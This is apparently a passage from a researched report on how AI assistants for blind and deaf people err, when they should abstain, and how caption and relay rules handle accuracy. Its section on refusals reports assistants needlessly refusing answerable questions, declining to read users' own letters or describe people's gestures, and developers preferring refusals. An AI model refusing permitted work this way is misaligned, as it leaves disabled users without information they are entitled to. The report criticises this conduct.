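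Ordinary smoke alarms provide some evidence that people disable alerts that go off needlessly. The NFPA, an American fire safety association, looked at home fires from 2009 to 2013 in which a smoke alarm was present but did not operate. In 46% of cases the batteries were missing or disconnected, and nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnecting an alarm. Cooking is the main cause of nuisance alarms, according to UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024). People disable these alarms even though a working one cuts the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to an NFPA figure in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). These figures cover all households, not deaf people with phone alerts, but muting a phone is easier than removing a smoke alarm's battery.

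*Not There Yet* (Huang, Chhabria and Jain, 2023) tested sound recognisers from Google, Apple and SoundWatch, a smartwatch app for deaf people, on 540 clips recorded in homes, in offices and outdoors. Each identified 80% to 84% of the clips correctly. Ten deaf and hard-of-hearing people then used SoundWatch, updated with a Google model, for three weeks. They found it useful, but the researchers concluded that such apps were not ready for daily life.

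According to a summary of the study, A11y Paradise's *Not There Yet*, six of the ten participants reported false alerts, such as a bird when clothes rustled or a fire alarm when a microwave beeped. These false alerts made users less responsive to the app. Four participants reported missed sounds, including emergency vehicles. Missed sounds may have been at least as common as false alerts, though, since a deaf person is far less likely to notice them.

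An assistant can cut false alarms without raising the threshold by taking the user's situation into account. *UbiHearo* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone app that uses signs of location and movement to judge what a sound means. When it detects a car horn, for example, it can tell a user who is indoors to ignore it and a user who is on the road to look out for the vehicle. Five deaf and hard-of-hearing people used the app for 21 days and pressed a "dislike" button when its output did not suit the situation.

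Participants disliked only 8% of the app's 33,880 outputs, but that still averaged about 26 unsuitable outputs per person per day. The true number may well be higher, because the researchers counted every output without a dislike as appropriate, and participants could not always tell when the app was wrong. A limit on false alerts should be a number per day or week, since a percentage doesn't show how often the device interrupts the user.

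Apps also miss sounds when they stop listening to save power. In tests by Wu and colleagues, listening twice in every ten seconds caught 80.5% of sound events, while listening four times caught 95.7%. A smoke alarm keeps sounding, so the app can still detect it a few seconds later, but a shouted warning may be over before the app listens again. A short gap is therefore much more harmful outdoors than in a bedroom.

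### How users rate errors

Several studies have asked blind and deaf people which errors they would put up with. *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) surveyed 41 blind people about three kinds of error that an indoor navigation aid might make. How acceptable they found an error depended on its kind and on the social and physical setting. The participants were predicting their reactions, which may differ from how they would react to a real error.

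*Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) examined how the context of use affects blind people's acceptance of navigation errors. Hong and Kacorri, summarising earlier research on the subject, write that some errors are manageable in familiar places but become a problem when they could embarrass the user in front of bystanders. The same wrong turn can therefore matter little in an empty corridor at work and a good deal in a crowded restaurant, and measuring how many metres off course the user went would not capture that difference.

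In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), 12 people with low vision spent a week using a phone app that highlights pavements, kerbs, vehicles and other objects in the camera's picture. They worried about errors that hid a hazard, such as when the app coloured a step as part of the pavement and hid the change in height, but they tolerated other errors. Five found some false detections useful because these drew attention to something that might be dangerous.

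All 12 participants could spot errors by comparing the picture with what they saw themselves. A blind pedestrian can't dismiss a false warning at a glance and may have to stop and search with a cane, so the same false detections would be more disruptive. The results don't automatically apply to blind users, although the preference for a false warning over a hidden step probably does.

Deaf people's priorities also change with the setting. Wu and colleagues surveyed 100 deaf and hard-of-hearing people aged 15 to 60. When indoors and still, 72% put accuracy first, but when outdoors and moving, 63% put speed first. A person at home can wait a few seconds to learn whether a noise was the doorbell, but a late warning about a car is useless. An app that always favored accuracy indoors and speed outdoors would still disappoint the 28% who did not put accuracy first indoors and the 37% who did not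 put speed first outdoors.

### Appearance and reputation

Some errors do harm even if the user never acts on them. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* describes an article by Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who used Be My Eyes as a mirror while applying skin-care products. The app told her that her skin fell short of an almost perfect example and that her face might be closer to her culture's idea of beauty if her jaw "was less elongated". A 20-year-old blind man choosing photos for a dating profile found that an AI model described his hair colour and expressions differently from how he imagined them, which he said could make a person feel insecure.

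The comment about the jaw is hard to score as right or wrong, because a photo can't show that a different jaw shape would be better. A sighted person can look in the mirror and disagree with the comment, but a blind person can only compare it with other people's opinions. Psychologists worry that these assessments could contribute to anxiety and depression, though the article includes no data on how often they do.

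The chief executive of Envision was surprised by how many customers used its app for help with make-up and outfits, and said their first question was often how they looked. Developers who class questions about clothing and appearance as low-stakes because nobody gets physically hurt may be underestimating their importance.

Caption errors may harm the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 American adults two one-minute clips of talks, one with accurate subtitles and one with errors. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, the least accurate of seven services the researchers tried, with an average word error rate of 31%. When the subtitles had errors, viewers rated the speakers about half a point lower on a five-point scale and rated what the speakers said about 0.4 points lower. They found the speakers less clear and less knowledgeable.

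The viewers had the sound on and could hear that the speaker had not said what the subtitles contained, but they still rated the speaker lower. Deaf viewers might judge more harshly, because they have only the text, or more kindly, because they know how often captions are wrong. The experiment can't show which. An earlier study found no effect on ratings, and Kadoma and colleagues think they found one because they kept the speaker's appearance and delivery the same across conditions.

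The researchers used AI-generated voices to give each speaker an American or an Indian accent. When the captions were equally bad, viewers marked speakers down by about the same amount for either accent. In real use, speech recognisers make more errors with some accents, so viewers would mark those speakers down more. The speaker may never see the captions and so be unable to correct them. A deaf manager who relies on captions in a job interview could underrate a good candidate without either of them knowing that the captions were the cause.

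### Who should set the weights

Existing accuracy measures already weight errors, whether or not anyone chose the weights carefully. Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, and the NER model uses a scale designed for live captions, not for reading prescriptions.

If engineers set the weights, they will tend to favour what they can easily count and what users complain about, and so overlook undetected errors. Engineers may also hand the judgement to software. In their main comparison of UbiHearo with other systems, Wu and colleagues used an AI model, Qwen3-Omni, to choose the more useful of two pieces of guidance, so the weights came from the model's training. The researchers separately asked 100 people to review four examples each. These reviewers judged the guidance actionable 87% of the time, but they were assessing whether the advice seemed sensible, not how much harm a mistake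 would do.

An insurer would judge errors by the claims they are likely to produce. An overdose with a hospital record would count heavily, while an insulting remark about someone's face, or any harm that nobody traced to the app, would count for little or nothing. Insurers might also prefer an assistant that refuses most medical questions, because a user who gets no answer seldom has anything to claim for.

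Users have the best claim to decide how much weight to give harms that fall mainly on them, especially embarrassment and interruption, which outsiders easily underrate. But users don't always agree. Although most participants in the NavSight study grouped objects by risk, they disagreed about which were riskiest. Two changed their settings only after a near miss, one adding bicycles and the other pedestrians. People can't easily judge the seriousness of a danger they haven't encountered, or of an error they have made many times without finding out.

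It would be sensible for testers to estimate the probabilities and detection rates, doctors and pharmacists to judge the severity of a wrong dose, and blind and deaf people to judge the social consequences. Users could then adjust the settings for ordinary errors, but not remove the protection against grave ones. UbiHearo takes a similar approach, adapting its guidance to each user's feedback but triggering an alert directly for sounds it has verified as critical to safety. Harm to other people needs separate treatment, because a user may be happy with rough captions that lead to someone else losing a job.

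The parties may still disagree about how bad each error is, but some disagreements don't change which assistant they would choose. In the example of the medicine labels, a user who thinks an omission is as bad as a misreading and a pharmacist who thinks it is twice as bad would choose the same assistant. An insurer who thinks it is a tenth as bad would choose the other. Developers can make such disputes easier to resolve by publishing the rate of each kind of error, so that people can apply their own weights. If the weights remain in dispute, a regulator can set separate limits for omissions and misreadings without deciding how many omissions are as bad as one misreading.

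## When an assistant should say it does not know

An assistant can avoid some harmful errors by saying it does not know when it is likely to be wrong. To do this, it needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

### Confidence and calibration

That estimate is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right; for example, answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

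Calibration is different from accuracy, and a calibrated app may still be unable to identify which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose two apps each read 1,000 labels and get 900 right. The first reports 90% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user tell which 100 answers are wrong. The second is also calibrated. It reports 99% confidence for 800 labels, of which it gets 792 right, and 54% for the other 200, of which it gets 108 right. If it declines to read the 200 doubtful labels, it gives eight wrong answers instead of 100, but the user also misses 108 correct answers.

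The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it computes for each word as it writes. If it gives "200" a probability of 0.97 and then "mg" a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.96. But these probabilities depend on wording as well as content. Chen and colleagues point out that words like "the" can get a high probability without carrying any meaning, and that closed commercial models may not provide the probabilities at all. A word can also be likely because labels usually contain it, whatever the photo shows. One of the methods that He and Chen (2026) compare in *From Knowing to Abstaining* checks for this. It adds visual noise to the photo in five patterns and measures how far the probability of the answer falls on average. If the probability hardly falls, the answer probably didn't come from the photo.

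Developers can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate. This works with any model, but the estimate is generated like the rest of the model's text and may not match how often its answers are correct.

A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. In the version that He and Chen tested, the model answers ten times and a second model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together only if each implies the other. If qₖ is the share of answers in group k, the disagreement is

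−Σ qₖ log qₖ

The entropy of the ten answers, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 if they all agree, 0.33 if nine are "200 mg" and one is "100 mg", and 0.69 if they split evenly between the two. Generating ten answers takes ten times the computing of generating one and, like taking several photos, does little to expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

### The rule for answering

Let p be the probability that the answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer, C the cost of an undetected error and A the cost of getting no answer. The detection rate is d, as before. If the assistant answers, the user gains B with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) the answer is wrong and the user misses the error, which costs C. Abstaining is worth −A, so the assistant should answer when

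pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)C > −A

Suppose that the assistant is 98% confident, the user notices half of the errors, and B and A are both 1. If the question is about a washing programme and a mistake costs 10, answering is worth

0.98 − 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.88

which is better than −1, so the assistant should answer. If the question is about a dose and a mistake costs 300, answering is worth

0.98 − 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = −2.02

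and the assistant should abstain, although it is exactly as confident as before.

Solving the inequality for p gives the lowest confidence that justifies an answer:

p = ((1 − d)C − A)/((1 − d)C + B)

The confidence threshold for answering is 67% for the washing programme and 98.7% for the dose. An assistant that uses one threshold for every task will therefore withhold too many answers about laundry or give too many unreliable answers about medicine.

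The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated. With a penalty of 100, an assistant that is right 98% of the time should answer. If it reports 98% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, answering has an expected value of −1.55, and it should have abstained.

Getting no answer does little harm to a user who can phone the pharmacy, but much more to one who is alone at night and needs the medicine now. At A = 5, the rule favours answering the question about the dose, since −2.02 is better than −5.

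The assistant can also answer with a warning, which is often better than answering without one or saying it does not know. If hearing "It looks like 200 mg, but the first digit is blurred" raises the share of wrong answers the user catches from 50% to 90%, the value of answering the question about the dose rises from −2.02 to 0.38. Experiments are needed to test whether warnings have this effect.

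### How well models recognise unanswerable photos

An assistant that refuses every question gives no wrong answers, so an assistant's abstention rate on unanswerable questions means little without its rate on answerable ones. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the LLaVA model declined 97% of unanswerable questions, but also 97% of answerable ones. Gemini Flash declined 60% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones.

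He and Chen tested 11 models on 300 questions about ordinary photos. Half the questions were unanswerable, usually because the relevant detail was too small or hidden from view. The models first answered the questions, then judged in a separate run whether each one was answerable.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined when answering | Unanswerable: recognised when judging | Answerable: wrongly judged unanswerable |
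|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |

When they simply answered, all four models responded with an answer to more than three quarters of the questions that could not be answered from the photo. These are smaller models, not their makers' strongest, and the photos were not taken by blind people. Qwen3.6-27B also vetted the unanswerable questions and graded the replies, so its own results may be too favourable. A human check of 100 questions found 93 correctly labelled.

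The last column matters more than it seems to, because most questions in daily life are answerable. In the Cornell diary study, about 12% were unanswerable. At the rates measured in the test, GPT-5.4-mini would rightly decline about 110 of 1,000 such questions and wrongly decline about 87, so 44% of its refusals would be unnecessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 would wrongly decline about 540.

The gap between judging and answering suggests that the models have information about what they can't see but don't use it. He and Chen found direct evidence of this in a small version of Qwen. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, one could tell which was which about 90% of the time from the model's internal signals as it answered. Like the Cornell researchers, He and Chen suspect that training rewards models for giving an answer. After they trained the model to decide first whether to answer,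 its share of correct decisions rose from 57% to 86%.

The wording of the "don't know" option can also affect how often a model abstains. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on scenes in fog and under water. When visibility in fog fell to 7.8 metres, one model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of questions. When the option read "I don't know", the same model chose it for only 53%. Two other models showed no such drop, and another picked the longer option for 96% of questions about clear images.

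Models also struggle with questions about where things are. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) included some that were unanswerable because something blocked the view. No model both declined to answer more than 55% of these unanswerable questions and was justified in more than 55% of its refusals.

A technique meant to reduce fabrications can make a model less likely to abstain. Contrastive decoding runs a model on the photo and on a noisy copy, then favours the words that the real photo makes more likely. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the basic version abstained only three times in 21,816 answers about photos of food. Telling the model to reply "unknown" when unsure does not fully solve this, because the instruction usually raises the probability of "unknown" more for the noisy copy than for the real photo, and the comparison then lowers that word's score.

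Their remedy is to score each possible next word as

s = g + α(c − r)

where g is its score with the photo and the instruction, c its score with the photo alone, and r its score with the noisy copy alone. The number α sets the strength of the comparison. Because the instruction appears only in g, the comparison can no longer cancel it.

This method beat every existing technique in the comparison on all nine models, using 512 VizWiz questions from blind people, of which 166 were unanswerable. The main score gives credit for right answers and justified abstentions, and zero for everything else. A wrong dose therefore scores the same as a needless refusal, which makes the score unsuitable for medicine labels.

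The evaluation also used a stricter score that deducts 1, 10 or 100 points for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. When answers are either right or wrong, the rule above then requires at least 50%, 91% or 99% confidence to answer, respectively. The new method beat basic contrastive decoding at all three penalties. But this score doesn't penalize refusals, even though a refusal leaves someone who needs to know what is in the bottle without an answer.

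### Telling users about doubt

A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems for blind people do not indicate how reliable each answer is, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) on the website Bioengineer.org. A general warning in the terms of use cannot replace this information because it is the same for a sharp photo as for a blurred one.

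Earlier researchers tried putting a single warning on a whole description, such as "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong". Chen and colleagues object that a long description mixes reliable and unreliable claims, and users can't tell from one figure which to doubt. In their own experiment, blind participants flagged many more false claims when they could compare nine descriptions. They also trusted the descriptions less, rating reliability on a seven-point scale at 5.8 for a single description, 4.8 for a list of nine and 3.9 for a merged version of the nine. Lower trust was appropriate because all the images were difficult, but the experiment doesn't show whether users would also doubt good descriptions of easy images.

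Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 liked a short summary of agreements and disagreements best. Participants disagreed about how to indicate the support for a claim. Five preferred to hear which models made the claim, four wanted percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two chose phrases such as "poorly supported", which others found ambiguous.

Cautious wording can mislead users if a model hedges only some of its guesses, because the others then sound more certain. When participants had only one description, they took phrases like "appears to be" as a sign of unreliability. One considered a description of a bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although descriptions of that image had some of the most factual errors.

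In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who wanted help with technical problems also preferred answers that flagged uncertainty over authoritative answers that might be wrong. But people may like warnings less when the warnings slow them down. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites an experiment in which crowdworkers gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. A developer who chooses features by satisfaction scores could therefore remove the most protective ones.

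For blind users, much of the burden is listening time. Thirteen of Chen and colleagues' participants said the list of nine descriptions was too much to process. If each description has 100 words, the list takes six minutes to hear at 150 words a minute. Many screen reader users listen faster than that, and *Audo-Sight* (2026) cites research in which some exceeded 500 words a minute. At that speed the list takes less than two minutes, but a spoken "probably" lasts about an eighth of a second, and it is unclear how often listeners would catch it. A hesitant tone might be even harder to notice. A separate sound before a doubtful number could work better, and it would be less likely to disappear when the user speeds up the voice.

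Captions can show doubt without extra text, for example by underlining words the recogniser is unsure of. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) is about using recognisers' confidence scores to point out errors to people correcting transcripts. They can replay a doubtful passage, but a deaf person on a live call has to keep reading.

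Underlining could also produce many false alarms. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong and underlines 60% of the wrong words and 5% of the right ones. At 150 words a minute, the reader sees about 12 underlined words a minute, of which seven are correct. Underlining also cannot show that a word is missing, such as when the recogniser drops "not" from "Do not take it with milk".

### Warnings about hazards

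The review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* also found that the commercial systems lack safety-first hazard interrupts, which are warnings of danger that cut into the assistant's speech. It proposes a framework that adapts the roles of user and device to the task.

For hazards, doubt is a reason to speak. Let q be the probability that there is a hazard ahead, M the harm of missing it and F the cost of a false warning. A warning is worthwhile when

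qM > (1 − q)F

If missing a step is 100 times as bad as a false warning, the assistant should warn the user whenever the chance of a step is above about 1%. The threshold should be higher if false warnings teach the user to ignore the assistant, because each one then does more harm.

If something covers the lens or the picture is too dark, the assistant should announce that it can no longer see the path rather than go silent, because a pedestrian may take silence to mean that the way is clear.

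### Handing over to a person

When an assistant can't answer safely, it can pass the request to a human. Suppose that a helper reads doses correctly 99.9% of the time, the user again notices half of the errors, and the delay and loss of privacy together cost 0.5. With the same figures as before, the options compare like this:

| | Washing programme (C = 10) | Dose (C = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | 0.88 | −2.02 |
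| Assistant abstains | −1 | −1 |
| Human helper answers | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The assistant should answer the question about the washing programme and pass the question about the dose to a human helper. If the user would find it so unpleasant to show the box to a stranger that the penalty for a handover exceeds about 1.85, giving no answer is better than handing over. Only the user can judge how unpleasant it would be, so the assistant should offer a handover rather than start one automatically.

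Handing a question over to a person is most useful when an error would be serious and hard to notice, and another photo is unlikely to help. If the only problem is that the label is out of frame, directions for moving the camera are faster and keep the matter private. For a question about a medication dose, the pharmacy may be a better choice than a sighted volunteer because its records don't depend on the photo.

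For *Indoor Navigation Challenges for People With Visual Impairments in a Clinical Setting* (2026), Puri, Annan and colleagues interviewed participants as they walked through a clinic. The participants preferred human assistance in complex areas, but many were willing to use AI guidance if it proved reliable. At a kerb, though, a remote helper may take too long to connect, so the assistant should first tell the user to stop.

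Be My Eyes has its AI assistant and its volunteers in the same app, but a good handover also depends on the assistant recognising that it needs help, which the tests above suggest it often won't. If it does, it can save the user time by passing the question and the photo to the volunteer, with the user's permission.

Handing a captioned call over to a human is more awkward, because the captioner has to join partway through, adds delay and hears the rest of the conversation. If only one instruction is in doubt, asking the nurse to confirm it is quicker and doesn't bring another person into the call.

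### When refusal denies access

One objection to this caution is that an assistant that often refuses to answer also denies its users access to information. A sighted person can read a letter without a company's permission, but a blind person who relies on an app can't if the app declines to read it. This objection is much stronger when the assistant could have answered than when the print is illegible and it has no reliable answer to give.

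The Cornell diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues contains many such cases, mostly involving text that the model treated as sensitive. The app also usually declined to describe people. Participants rated text reading as unsatisfying or untrustworthy more often than other uses, partly because they couldn't predict when the app would refuse. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they tried their system on pictures of people. GPT-4o refused to describe them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered little more than "well-defined eyebrows".

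Refusals like these come from content rules meant to protect other people, so a better photo or a more accurate model won't remove them. An app that could name any stranger from a photo would help stalkers as well as blind users, and a sighted passer-by can't name strangers either. But anyone in the room can see that a man is smiling or that a woman is holding out her hand. Refusing to describe these gestures does little to protect the people making them, and it keeps a blind person out of an exchange that everyone else can follow.

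The case for refusing to read names and addresses in the user's own post is weaker still. The user then has to show the letter to a neighbour or a volunteer, which undermines the privacy the refusal is supposed to protect. Refusing also wouldn't stop a sighted thief from reading a stolen letter.

Developers and insurers have reason to prefer refusals, because refusals seldom lead to a claim. A developer who acts on this preference treats A as zero in the rule, which raises the confidence needed for an answer about the washing programme from 67% to 83%. The added refusals may not make users safer. If an app declines 200 questions and its users take them to a less careful app that gets 30% wrong, they receive 60 wrong answers, none of which appears in the first app's error rate.

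An assistant that refuses should give the reason. A user who hears only "I can't help with that" may assume the photo was blurred and keep taking new ones. If the assistant says "The address is legible, but I'm not allowed to read it," the user knows to try another app or ask a person. If it says "Glare covers the number after the name of the medicine," the user knows to turn the box, and the assistant can still read out the name.

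## What equivalent access means in law and standards

Laws in many countries give blind and deaf people a right to information that others can see or hear. Most of these laws require a service to work as well for disabled people as for everyone else, but leave open how many mistakes that allows. Few include a reliability requirement, such as a maximum rate of undetected errors for each task.

### Three legal ideas

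American relay services connect people who can't hear or speak on the telephone with people who can. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a relay service must let a deaf, hard-of-hearing, deafblind or speech-disabled person communicate in a manner functionally equivalent to an ordinary voice call. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 directs the Commission to make these services available "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner", so the state of the technology and the cost both matter.

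The definition sets no limit on errors, but a regulator could derive one from it. Suppose hearing callers mishear 1% of the instructions they get by phone and notice 80% of those mistakes. They are then misled by 0.2% of instructions. If deaf callers are entitled to be misled no more often than that, someone who can't detect any caption errors needs captions that get at most 0.2% of instructions wrong. These figures are invented, and to use the method, someone would have to measure how often hearing callers misunderstand each other.

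The same act requires state and local governments, and businesses such as clinics, pharmacies and shops, to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others, a duty known as effective communication. They may have to provide an interpreter, captions or someone to read a document aloud. Justice Department rules define a qualified interpreter or reader as one who works effectively, accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary needed, but the rules don't specify an acceptable error rate. The standard for effectiveness depends on the length, complexity and context of the exchange. Written notes may be enough for buying a kettle but not for discussing surgery. Of the three ideas, this one comes closest to limiting errors according to the harm they would cause.

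Enforcement usually starts with a complaint, so it misses errors that users don't notice. Organisations can also refuse a request that would be an undue burden.

Whether a product or web page conforms to a technical standard does not depend on who uses it. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, are a list of pass-or-fail criteria. For example, an image that conveys information needs a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose, and videos with sound need captions. A page conforms only if it fully meets every criterion at the chosen level, so the guidelines, read literally, permit no false descriptions. But publishers often rely on automatic checkers, which can detect a missing image description but usually not a wrong one. If an online pharmacy describes a picture of a 200 mg box as "100 mg tablets", the page will probably pass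 the automatic check.

The European standard EN 301 549 incorporates WCAG criteria and adds others, some with numerical limits, for phones, software and video players. A player must show a recorded caption within 100 milliseconds of its time stamp, and a live caption within 100 milliseconds of receiving it. Because these limits apply only to the player, it can meet them even when a live caption has the wrong words or left the captioner ten seconds late.

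### Caption rules with and without a number

The FCC adopted quality rules for television captions in 2014. Captions must be accurate, matching the spoken words in order and paraphrasing only where time requires it. They must also be synchronous with the speech as far as possible, run from the beginning of the programme to the end, and not cover faces or other important parts of the picture. The FCC makes allowances for live programmes and has set no numerical threshold for any of these four qualities. It later required captions in video meetings to be accurate and synchronous, also without a numerical threshold.

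Dropping either "not" or "the" from a warning about tap water breaks the accuracy rule, but the regulator can treat the missing "not" as far more serious because it has no fixed score to apply. The lack of a fixed score also means that a broadcaster can't know in advance how many mistakes are too many, and a viewer who complains can't show that the broadcaster has exceeded a limit.

Since 2019, Canada's broadcasting regulator has required captions on live English-language programmes to score at least 98 on a Canadian version of NER, the measure that weights errors by seriousness. Ofcom, the British regulator, had broadcasters use NER to measure samples of their live subtitles between 2013 and 2015. It published the results but did not make a score of 98 a legal minimum.

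A numerical requirement makes a breach easier to prove, but the parties may still dispute the score, because an NER score depends on the instructions the raters follow.

The WCAG criteria for captions apply whether a person or a program wrote them. In separate guidance, the World Wide Web Consortium advises that automatic captions don't meet accessibility requirements unless someone has confirmed that they are fully accurate. An editor can confirm this for a recorded lecture before publication, but nobody can for a live one, because viewers read each caption within seconds of its creation. Read literally, the guidance would rule out unedited automatic captions at every live event, even where they are better than a human captioner's.

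WCAG is also much stricter than NER about omissions. The consortium lists it as a failure when captions omit some of the dialogue or important sound effects, while NER usually deducts half a point for a missing sentence. So the same captions could satisfy Canada's broadcasting regulator but fail WCAG.

### The American relay proposal of January 2026

The FCC's rules for relay calls come closer than most regulators' rules to a reliability requirement for a perception assistant. Deaf Americans can use three main kinds of relay over the internet. With captioned telephone service, users speak for themselves, listen as well as they can and read captions of the other person's words. With IP Relay, users type, a voice speaks their words to the other person, and the reply comes back as text. With video relay, a sign language interpreter joins the call. Telephone companies pay into a fund that covers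 the cost.

The FCC decided in 2018 to allow captioned calls with no human captioner and has certified several companies to provide them since 2020. In late 2024 it certified InnoCaption and Nagish, now called Rylo, to run IP Relay with software in both directions. It did this without a numerical standard for accuracy. It proposed measures for captioned calls in 2020 and was still developing them in January 2026.

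The FCC defends automatic captions by arguing that they "frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human captioning" and are faster and cheaper. It cites tests at its own laboratory. A coalition of advocates and researchers had raised concerns about fully automatic IP Relay in real calls and asked for objective measures.

The January 2026 notice covers many other subjects, from user registration to calls to American embassies. It includes no draft limits on accuracy, but its questions about accuracy are the right ones.

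One open question is whether the standard should be stricter for IP Relay than for captioned telephone calls. The FCC believes that most users of captioned calls combine the text with some remaining hearing, while most IP Relay users have only the text. The formula for the error ceiling supports a stricter standard for IP Relay. Suppose the tolerable rate of undetected errors is 0.2% of instructions. If people with some hearing notice 60% of caption errors, their captions can have an error rate of at most 0.5%. If people who rely on text alone notice 20%, the limit for them is 0.25%. No study has measured these detection rates, so the FCC would have to commission one or choose the stricter limit as a precaution.

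The type of service is only a rough guide to what a user can hear. Some people with captioned phones hear almost nothing on a call. IP Relay is also open to people with speech disabilities, some of whom hear well and could catch nearly every mistake in the text. A stricter limit for IP Relay alone would not protect those captioned phone users, and it would give IP Relay users who hear well more protection than they need. But both services use the same speech recognisers, so a provider that improved its software to meet the stricter limit could easily offer the improvement to users of both.

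The FCC also asks whether IP Relay should have a different limit on delay, since the user takes time to type a reply. Accuracy trades off against delay, so if IP Relay users would accept an extra second, the provider could use it to meet a stricter limit on errors.

The options for who does the testing include an independent body chosen by the FCC and the providers themselves. A provider that tests itself has an incentive to use clear voices and quiet rooms. The FCC asks whether companies that offer both software and human relay should report separate results for each, and whether results should appear on a public dashboard. It also asks how to test calls by people who use braille displays or screen readers, which matters because a speech recogniser may correct a word after a deafblind reader has moved on to the next line of braille.

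If a provider fails, the FCC could require a plan for improvement, withhold or reduce payment until the service meets the standard, or consider the results when renewing the provider's certification. In the notice, the FCC asks for views on each option.

Another proposal would help users catch errors. Deaf people who sign on a video relay call can't hear how the interpreter voices their words, so the FCC asks whether providers should have to caption the interpreter's speech. Signers could then check it, much as hearing people hear themselves talk. The FCC also asks about captioning the hearing caller directly, which would give the deaf person each sentence in both sign from the interpreter and text from software. The two are likely to contain different mistakes, so a disagreement between them would be a useful warning. However, the FCC recognises that because English and American Sign Language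 differ in grammar, a signer who keeps comparing the two may lose track of the conversation.

### What the relay fund pays for

The fund pays providers by the minute. The notice gives the rates for the year to June 2026, and the FCC's *Order* (2026) sets the rates for the following year.

| Service | To June 2026 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned calls, software only | $1.05 | $0.95 |
| Captioned calls with a human captioner | $1.40 plus possible supplement | $1.45 plus possible $0.23 |
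| IP Relay, software or human | $2.1970 | $2.2710 |

The $0.23 supplement applies when the captioner earns at least $18.38 an hour. For a ten-minute call, a provider now receives $9.50 for automatic captions, $14.50 to $16.80 for captions with human help, and $22.71 for IP Relay.

The FCC is concerned that a company offering both services might bill captioned calls as IP Relay, or steer users towards IP Relay, to collect the higher rate. One remedy it suggests is to pay the lower rate unless the provider's records show that the user's typed words were converted to speech.

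The rates may also affect reliability. An IP Relay provider earns the same per minute whether software or an operator handles the call, so it gains by replacing operators with software. According to the FCC, T-Mobile is the only company still offering IP Relay with human operators. InnoCaption has suggested that the FCC consider separate rates for software and human operators. None of the rates in the table depends on accuracy. A call lasts longer and earns the provider more when the user keeps asking the nurse to repeat herself. Reducing payment for poor results would give providers a direct financial reason to avoid errors.

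Public comments on the proposal were due by 16 April and replies by 18 May (Federal Register, 2026). The FCC appears not to have settled the accuracy questions yet. In June it extended the existing payment formula for IP Relay by up to a year, pending further action. In August it issued a *Report and Order* (2026) in the same proceeding, but this dealt with an old text format for text telephones.

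### The argument over a human option

The FCC also asks whether human operators should remain. It could require every IP Relay provider to offer one, or let users keep choosing between automatic and human services.

In a separate proceeding on captioned telephone calls, the advocacy group TDI, the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America had already asked the FCC to let users switch to a human captioner whenever the software fails (TDI, *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations*, 2024). They argued that functional equivalence requires this because users can't change providers in the middle of a call. In a prison or an emergency shelter, users may not be able to choose the provider at all.

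The organisations also objected to judging a service by its average. One provider, ClearCaptions, had reported that 89% of the automatically captioned calls it evaluated in June 2021 had an accuracy of 95%. The organisations wanted to know who was on the remaining calls, about one in nine. A user whose mother has a strong accent may get bad captions every time she calls, even if the average is good.

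Some providers replied that a choice could confuse older users, a claim TDI and its partners called offensive. These providers also said that users don't have enough information to know when a human would do better. TDI and its partners argued that users can best tell when captions are failing because they are the ones trying to follow them.

Letting users ask for a human captioner works well when captions turn to nonsense, but a user who reads a plausible error has no reason to ask. ClearCaptions transfers calls to a captioner when its software predicts that speech recognition will do badly, which could catch some cases the user would miss. The software could also warn of a bad line and offer a captioner, while still letting the user ask for one at any time.

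Cost is a more serious objection. Nagish argued that companies without call centres would have to set them up and hire captioners. TDI pointed out that another provider, CaptionCall, was willing to explore selling human captioning to its competitors. The organisations also expected providers to learn from the switches, since each one marks a call on which the software performed poorly. Those records would be valuable but would include only the failures that users noticed.

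In August 2026, TDI and nine other organisations of deaf, blind and deafblind people and their allies cited a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in their comments on a report to Congress (TDI, 2026). Only 4% of survey participants found AI captions extremely accurate. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, 24% reported caption mistakes that had affected them negatively, compared with 15% of disabled participants who could hear.

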